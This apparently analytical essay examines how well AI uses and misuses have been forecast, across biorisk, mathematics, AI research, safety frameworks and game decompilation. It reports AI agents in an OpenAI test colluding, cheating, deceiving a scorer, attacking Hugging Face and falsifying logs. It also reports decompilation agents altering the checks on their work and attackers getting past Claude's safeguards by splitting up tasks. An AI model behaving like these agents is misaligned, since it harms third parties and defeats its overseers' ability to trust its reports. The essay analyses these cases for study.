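A later survey found the opposite error in forecasts of how much such models would help beginners. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted how many novices would complete all three main tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their median forecasts with the results.

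| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could not show whether AI helped a little or not at all. But a success rate of 27% would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group, so the median forecast was clearly much too high. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even though they knew the work best.

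*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the studies of AI and biological risk and judged them early, often speculative and limited in their methods. That judgment might have led forecasters to expect less. The trial partly supports this caution, but only for beginners using mid-2025 models. It did not test whether AI helps trained biologists, who need less teaching and could do more harm.

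By April 2025 AI had matched the virologists, so the first survey's estimates implied a risk of about 1.5% for 2028. But when the institute asked the second group of forecasters later in 2025, their median estimate was again 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they saw the results of the trial. The two groups contained different people and the questions differed slightly, but the forecast did not visibly rise once the condition was met. People apparently overestimate how much a test result will alarm them. The test may also have turned out to be a less reliable sign of danger than the experts had supposed.

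Such epidemics would be too rare to show which estimate is right. A risk of 0.3% a year means one in about 330 years, and 1.5% means one in about 67, so a 2028 without an epidemic would fit either. The 0.4% estimate also depends on developers keeping their best models private, but the NCSC has found that cyberattackers already use open models.

### Mathematics and AI research

Early forecasts of AI in mathematics were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years. The earliest good candidate came in 1996, when a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s.

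Later forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would routinely choose and prove theorems good enough for top journals. The median answer was about 2060. In 2021 professional forecasters working for the statistician Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would reach 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%.

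The same forecasters expected 57% on a broad exam of general knowledge, and the result was 68%. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, attributes both figures to MATH. But the next figure it gives, 86.4% for GPT-4, is that model's score on the general exam.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about catastrophic risks and AI. The median forecast for when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030 among experts and 2035 among superforecasters. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Even some of the forecasts about computing prices and spending, which concern capacity rather than its use, looked wrong by 2023, as Hadshar points out in a post written with the institute.

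On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how he found it with the company's model Claude. Computer checks have confirmed the proof. The result does not quite meet the 2016 definition, because a human chose the problem and guided the early work, but the researchers who answered 2060 still seem to have been wrong by decades.

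Forecasters named AI research as a use of new computing capacity as early as 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He thought such a machine would probably exist by 2000. Forecasters have struggled ever since to predict when AI will reach such milestones. Hadshar notes that between 2020 and 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median date for AI that would transform the world from 2050 to 2040.

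The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI overtaking the best human programmers in 2027. The group then moved its dates later, and by 2026 even the author who expected AI to replace the best AI researchers soonest gave only a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, all the authors thought AI would probably replace the best AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

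Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had similar evidence. After seeing internal data, it estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. METR thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

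Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports a test in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results. Progress on well-specified tasks, such as formal proofs, may not carry over by 2027 to choosing which research idea to pursue, which has no clear measure of success.

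### Attacks that no user asked for

Lists of AI misuse usually assume that a person intends harm. But in July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, without being told to.

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent received a description of a software flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The designers of the exercises had unintentionally included some that were impossible. They told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% of the flaws allowed a full exploit, so roughly a third of the exercises may have been impossible to solve without cheating.

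METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They soon worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise without solving it. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag they had got by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check. Hundreds of the agents then looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

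Some agents also tried to falsify their own records. About 7% of the records METR examined contained commands disguised as other commands, all on a small scale. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models to read the records, so their counts are approximate. A small part of the activity was missing from the data. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR wrote that it had removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

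AI safety researchers had predicted behaviour of this general kind for years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described how an AI system might raise its score by interfering with whatever measured its success. In 2024 OpenAI had reported a small example, in which its o1 model faced a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model found a way into the system running the test and got the flag it had been asked to find from there. In 2025 *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, warned that groups of AI agents might collude against their developers' wishes.

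None of these warnings described hundreds of agents organising an attack on another company in the middle of a test. Cotra had argued in 2022 that ordinary training methods could lead AI systems to deceive people and take control, and she was one of METR's investigators. Even so, Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, lists five things she had wrong when she started:

- how many agents took part
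- how much they communicated
- why they attacked
- how readily some risked failing their own exercise to help the others
- how far they went to alter their records

She had assumed, for example, that they were stealing answers. In typical known cases from six months earlier, a single agent had edited a test or opened an answer file.

The researchers who worried about AI systems' own behaviour therefore anticipated the right kind of event, but not its size or date. The 2018 and 2019 lists of misuse did not cover it because they dealt with deliberate harm by people. In similar accidents over the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords, as Martin reported in September.

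Cotra considers the attack more than halfway to AI taking control, first of the company that runs it. Her estimate is hard to assess because nobody has a scale for measuring this. One reader of her post thought that the agents might just have been trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. METR's evidence also fits this explanation, but a hidden attack by agents trying to finish a task could do just as much damage.

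Cotra also forecast in August 2026 that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company against its wishes. She was less definite about whether any agents would do it.

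## How to prepare for uses that cannot be listed in advance

In her August forecast, Cotra was more confident about what agents would be able to do than about what they would do. The record suggests that this difference in confidence is justified. But developers and governments have to choose which uses to guard against before they know what people will do, and the history of computing helps more with some of those choices than with others.

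### Whether the record transfers

Frontier AI has most of the features that made earlier uses of computing hard to foresee. The same model serves lawyers, schoolchildren and fraudsters, and more than a billion people can try whatever occurs to them. Many possible uses still need something else first, such as a cheap robot or a court ruling. AI forecasts have already had similar misses. The expert lists of 2018 and 2019 left out fake nude pictures, homework and emotional attachment to chatbots.

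The best counterargument is that misuse is a narrower subject than use. Criminals and hostile states still want money, secrets, sabotage and occasionally mass death. A forecaster can start from those aims and ask whether a model helps with each, which is easier than guessing whether households will store recipes on a computer. The 2019 London workshop named six of the eight kinds of AI-assisted crime that became important, about the same share as the best lists of ordinary uses got right.

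Watching how people use a new technology also can't warn anyone of a rare catastrophe in time. AT&T needed about three years to find out that few firms wanted a Picturephone, and lost only money. But if an epidemic is the first sign that a model can help someone start one, the discovery comes too late to prevent it. There is also less time to watch. Six years passed between MIT's mail command and mail between computers on the ARPANET, while AISI's estimate of how fast AI's hacking ability improves went out of date within months.

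These arguments are strong for attacks that a small group could carry out in pursuit of one old aim. For those attacks, an expert list is worth having and should include unlikely entries. The arguments are weak for harms that many people cause in small ways, which is where the lists failed. Knowing criminals' aims did not help the London workshop foresee how many people fake sexual images would harm. The arguments don't fit the attack on Hugging Face, because no person intended it.

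### Thresholds for capability

Capability is usually easier to forecast than use, and developers' safety policies are based on capability. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Each policy sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has committed in advance to strengthen protection against misuse or theft. The developer tests new models against these thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic added such protection to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons, and it could make that decision without predicting whether anyone would seek such help.

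A threshold still depends on an assumed use. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model reached the "High" level in biology if it gave novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. This definition specifies a user, a purpose and a type of weapon. The next level concerned experts making new threats. A trained biologist who wants to make a known threat faster fits neither definition, and the trial with 153 novices could not show how much AI helps such a person.

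Choosing which categories to track is also a forecast of use. In its first framework, in December 2023, OpenAI tracked hacking, weapons, persuasion and the model's own autonomy, and promised to search for "unknown unknowns". It dropped persuasion from the 2025 version, which it said it would handle through its other rules. Neither version had a threshold for sexual images or emotional reliance. This was partly deliberate, because the frameworks cover only the most severe harms, but a developer can follow its framework perfectly and still be unprepared for the harms that millions of people encounter.

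Thresholds also give little information about price. A break-in that costs $100,000 in computing is within reach of states, but almost anyone could pay $168, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest network. Moore got his 1965 list of uses by asking what electronics could do at a given cost. Developers could publish the cost of each dangerous task beside the success rate and extrapolate both.

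The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, combines a fixed list of risks with an open one. Signatories that develop the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must also use evidence from incidents and similar models to list other serious risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and write scenarios for the risks they identify. Their testing must include some open-ended work that looks for unexpected behaviour. Judging by the record so far, the open list is more valuable, because the fixed one covers dangers that experts had already named by 2018. But each developer writes its own open list and has an incentive to keep it short, since a shorter list means less work.

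The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarises research for governments and makes no policy recommendations. It describes threat modelling (working out step by step how someone could cause a harm) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). It also warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict what happens after release. Threat modelling starts from a harm that somebody has thought of, so it improves a forecast's precision (the share of predicted uses that occur) more than its recall (the share of actual uses that were predicted).

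### Asking more kinds of people

Red teams consist largely of security researchers, biologists and other specialists. A wider group would probably have anticipated more uses. In 2018 the moderators removing face-swapped pornography from Reddit knew more about the main use of deepfakes than the attendees of a conference on political misuse. In 2022 secondary-school teachers could have predicted that pupils would use ChatGPT for homework. Developers could consult teachers, moderators, carers and fraud investigators for a day each at little cost.

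Broad consultation can also fail. The 1,464 people who answered the 2014 survey came from many fields, but their main themes still left out chatbots. People are good at describing needs they already have, so consultation should find more misuse of familiar kinds than anyone can guard against. Someone then has to rank the suggestions, and Roberts made his mistake about electronic mail at that step.

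### Release in stages

The British scholar David Collingridge wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt useless rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to harm if they wait.

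Collingridge advised choosing options that people can easily reverse and finding errors early. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem of unforeseen uses. Staged release follows his advice. A developer can open a model to growing groups of users and check at each step how they use it. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by publishing larger and larger versions of the model instead.

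Larger release stages can reveal rarer uses. If one user in 10,000 would discover some harmful use, the chance that at least one tester finds it is about 10% with 1,000 testers, 63% with 10,000, and almost 100% with 100,000. Small trials are therefore poor at finding unusual uses, and Time Warner's trial in 4,000 homes could not have shown what millions of people would do with a fast line. A use that only one person in ten million would attempt, such as building a pathogen, will probably not appear until the last stage, so the developer has to look for the capability instead.

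Collingridge's dilemma is milder for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can quickly change it for every user. But the dilemma remains, because users grow attached to a model, as OpenAI found when it withdrew GPT-4o.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw the model, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Competitors' releases also limit how long a cautious developer can hold back a dangerous ability. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In September its security team compared the model with GLM-5.3, from a Chinese series of models with public weights (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2026). On 100 tasks in exploiting software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, while the previous GLM never did. The percentages are too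 small to rank the two models with confidence. On this test, the restriction gave defenders about five months, which is useful only to those who spent the time fixing their software.

### Watching what people do

Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, looks for uses of Claude without a predefined list. An AI model summarises each conversation, and the system groups similar summaries, names each group and drops private details and very small groups. Analysts see only the groups. In a million conversations, the largest group was building web and mobile apps, at over 10%, but Clio also found people using Claude to interpret dreams and run games of *Dungeons & Dragons*. On artificial conversations with known topics, it identified the right topic 94% of the time. It also exposed a network of accounts writing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules.

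A system like this would have detected the growing use of AI for homework or emotional support within weeks. It is worse at detecting people who hide their purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had split the job into harmless-looking pieces and told the model it was working for a security firm. Anthropic noticed the pattern of activity and closed the accounts, but by then the group had broken into a few of its targets.

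Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports about cases of misuse. The reports give other companies early warning of new methods, but they have the same weakness as the old collections of bad predictions. The companies choose which cases to print and can print only those they caught, so nobody can calculate from the reports how common a misuse is.

Once a model's weights are public, users can run it on their own machines and strip out its safeguards, and the developer sees at most a count of downloads. Others have to look for traces of misuse, such as fake images on a website or the tools that investigators find after an attack. Those traces appear after the harm, and a covert use may leave none.

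### Defences that do not depend on the forecast

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for relying on resilience, the ability of institutions to absorb and repair harm whatever its source. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large but to spread over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly and safety rules slow them further. They think governments should not try to restrict powerful models to a few companies, since this is hard to enforce and concentrates power and risk. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the defence in email filters and browsers.

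The argument fits most of the record, including the slow move away from mainframes. The objection is that attackers and AI developers adopt AI faster than hospitals do. A criminal needs no one's approval to use an agent, and a company that uses AI to speed up its own research doesn't need other organisations to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this objection. In a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project in November 2025, they agreed that AI able to do nearly all human work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. The two groups disagree about whether it will arrive soon.

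Some defences are worth having on either view. Requiring staff to call back on a known number before making a large payment would probably have saved Arup the $25 million it lost to a fake video call, however the criminals made the call. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires websites to remove intimate pictures within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, whether the pictures came from a camera or an AI model. Checks on orders of synthetic DNA work whether or not the customer had help from AI.

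Even general defences need updating for particular uses. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of known toxins could evade the software that screens DNA orders. After the makers patched it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Resilience also takes years to build and competes for money with problems people can already see. It is weakest against an epidemic, because repair comes only after people have died, so it cannot replace safeguards on the models themselves.

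### AI that rebuilds source code

Programmers write readable source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the machine code that customers receive. Decompiling means working backwards from the finished program to readable code. Fans of old video games have done this by hand for years, often to a strict standard called matching, which requires code that the original compiler turns into an exact copy of the file on the game cartridge. In 2026 AI agents took over much of this work, which makes it a good test of whether anyone could have foreseen a new use.

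The first signs were public. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Chris Lewis reported that an unattended agent had made more progress decompiling the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2* in three weeks than he had in the previous three months. He extrapolated that about 79% of its functions, the small units that make up a program, could be decompiled this way. Willison had shared this with his many readers by 6 December 2025. But early in 2026 Lewis wrote in *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation* that he had stalled at around 75%, "this time perhaps for good". In May, *ProgramBench* (2026) tested nine models on recreating whole programs from the finished file and its documentation, and none fully recreated any of them.

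The game was fully decompiled within months of the stall. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis credits newer models, but gives more credit to the volunteers who answered his questions and solved some of the last functions themselves. His forecast of 79% was a good estimate for the model he had, but it turned out wrong because he could not know how soon better models would come.

Capability tests gave a confusing picture too. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) uses 19 programs that experts wrote from scratch, so that no model could have seen them in training. On 1 September the best model listed, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved none of the game programs, although it completed more than half of the individual tasks on them. According to Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026), OpenAI was reporting by early October that GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the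 whole benchmark at the first attempt, against 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who had relied on the September result for games would have underestimated what models could do by October.

Maurice Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) describes three months of work on a first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as the 2009 *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, 500 billion tokens would cost $50,000, too much for most hobbies. Heumann started with one flat-rate subscription and later added another. Lewis sent routine work to a cheaper open-weight model because the better one used up his allowance in days. A fixed monthly fee brought hobbyists in, and a forecaster who looked only at the price per token would have missed this.

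TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* names three complements to AI agents in decompilation: years of groundwork by volunteers, mature tools, and an automatic check that tells an agent whether its code matches the original. Heumann's first month shows how much the check matters. His agents rebuilt about 80% of the game, which started up and loaded its maps, but much of the code was wrong, and the reviewing agent had accepted the other agents' excuses. The project recovered once it had an automatic test, and 83% of the functions now match exactly. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) found the same problem in systems built for decompilation, whose code behaved less like the original program as it compiled more often.

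Agents also tamper with the checks on their work. One of Lewis's agents could not get a function to match, so it changed the stored fingerprint of the original game that his test compared against. Another agent, rebuilding a 2001 Game Boy Advance game, altered the compiler, according to GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*.

Of the things needed alongside computing capacity, permission is the one whose absence is most likely to hold back commercial use. Heumann took down two earlier posts and blames "corporate America". In a Hacker News thread from August, programmers disagreed about whether rebuilt code infringes the original's copyright.

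**Users.** *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) lists the users as speedrunners looking for glitches, fans moving games to new machines, people who modify games, archivists, and some who enjoy the puzzle. A security expert would have thought first of attackers looking for flaws in software whose source code is secret. One person in the Hacker News thread was decompiling a laptop's start-up software to get working drivers. Companies have an interest as well, since many banks still run decades-old programs that few employees understand. Koebler also reports AI-written copies of Adobe's and Microsoft's office and design software that mostly work.

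Safeguards can wrongly flag these users. Quesma, a software company, warns that pasting disassembled code into a chatbot may get an account flagged, as happened to a friend of the author. Like a threshold, a filter that treats decompiling as hacking depends on an assumption about how people will use the system.

Few people would have listed the effect on the hobbyists themselves. In October the website decomp.dev, which tracked fans' progress, announced that it was closing. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), its founder thought AI was useful when used carefully but objected to people who copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and rushed out poor versions. Many members had worked on the games to understand them, and a finished file did not give them that understanding.

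The table gives five scorable predictions for 31 December 2027. The probabilities are rough judgements, and anyone who disagrees can write down their own and be scored on the same predictions.

| Prediction | Chance | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| At least twice as many rebuilt games are publicly listed as in November 2026 | 85% | Count the entries on one list chosen now |
| A publisher sells an old game and says that AI helped rebuild its source code | 60% | The publisher's announcement |
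| A national cyber agency reports an attack through a flaw that criminals or spies found by decompiling with AI | 45% | The agency's report |
| An American or EU court rules on whether AI-decompiled code infringes copyright | 15% | The judgment |
| A widely reported use appears outside games, copying, repair, security and the replacement of old business software | 50% | Three judges, by majority |

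The chances add up to 2.55, so a forecaster who accepts them should expect two or three of the five to come true. The last row gives a figure for the forecast's own recall, which none of the old lists did. The first row needs a fallback source for checking the result. Read Only Memo, a site about old games, keeps a public list that it updated on 12 November, but its editor already calls many of the AI-made additions "slop" and may stop adding them. Decomp.dev would have been the obvious source a year earlier, but it no longer takes new entries.
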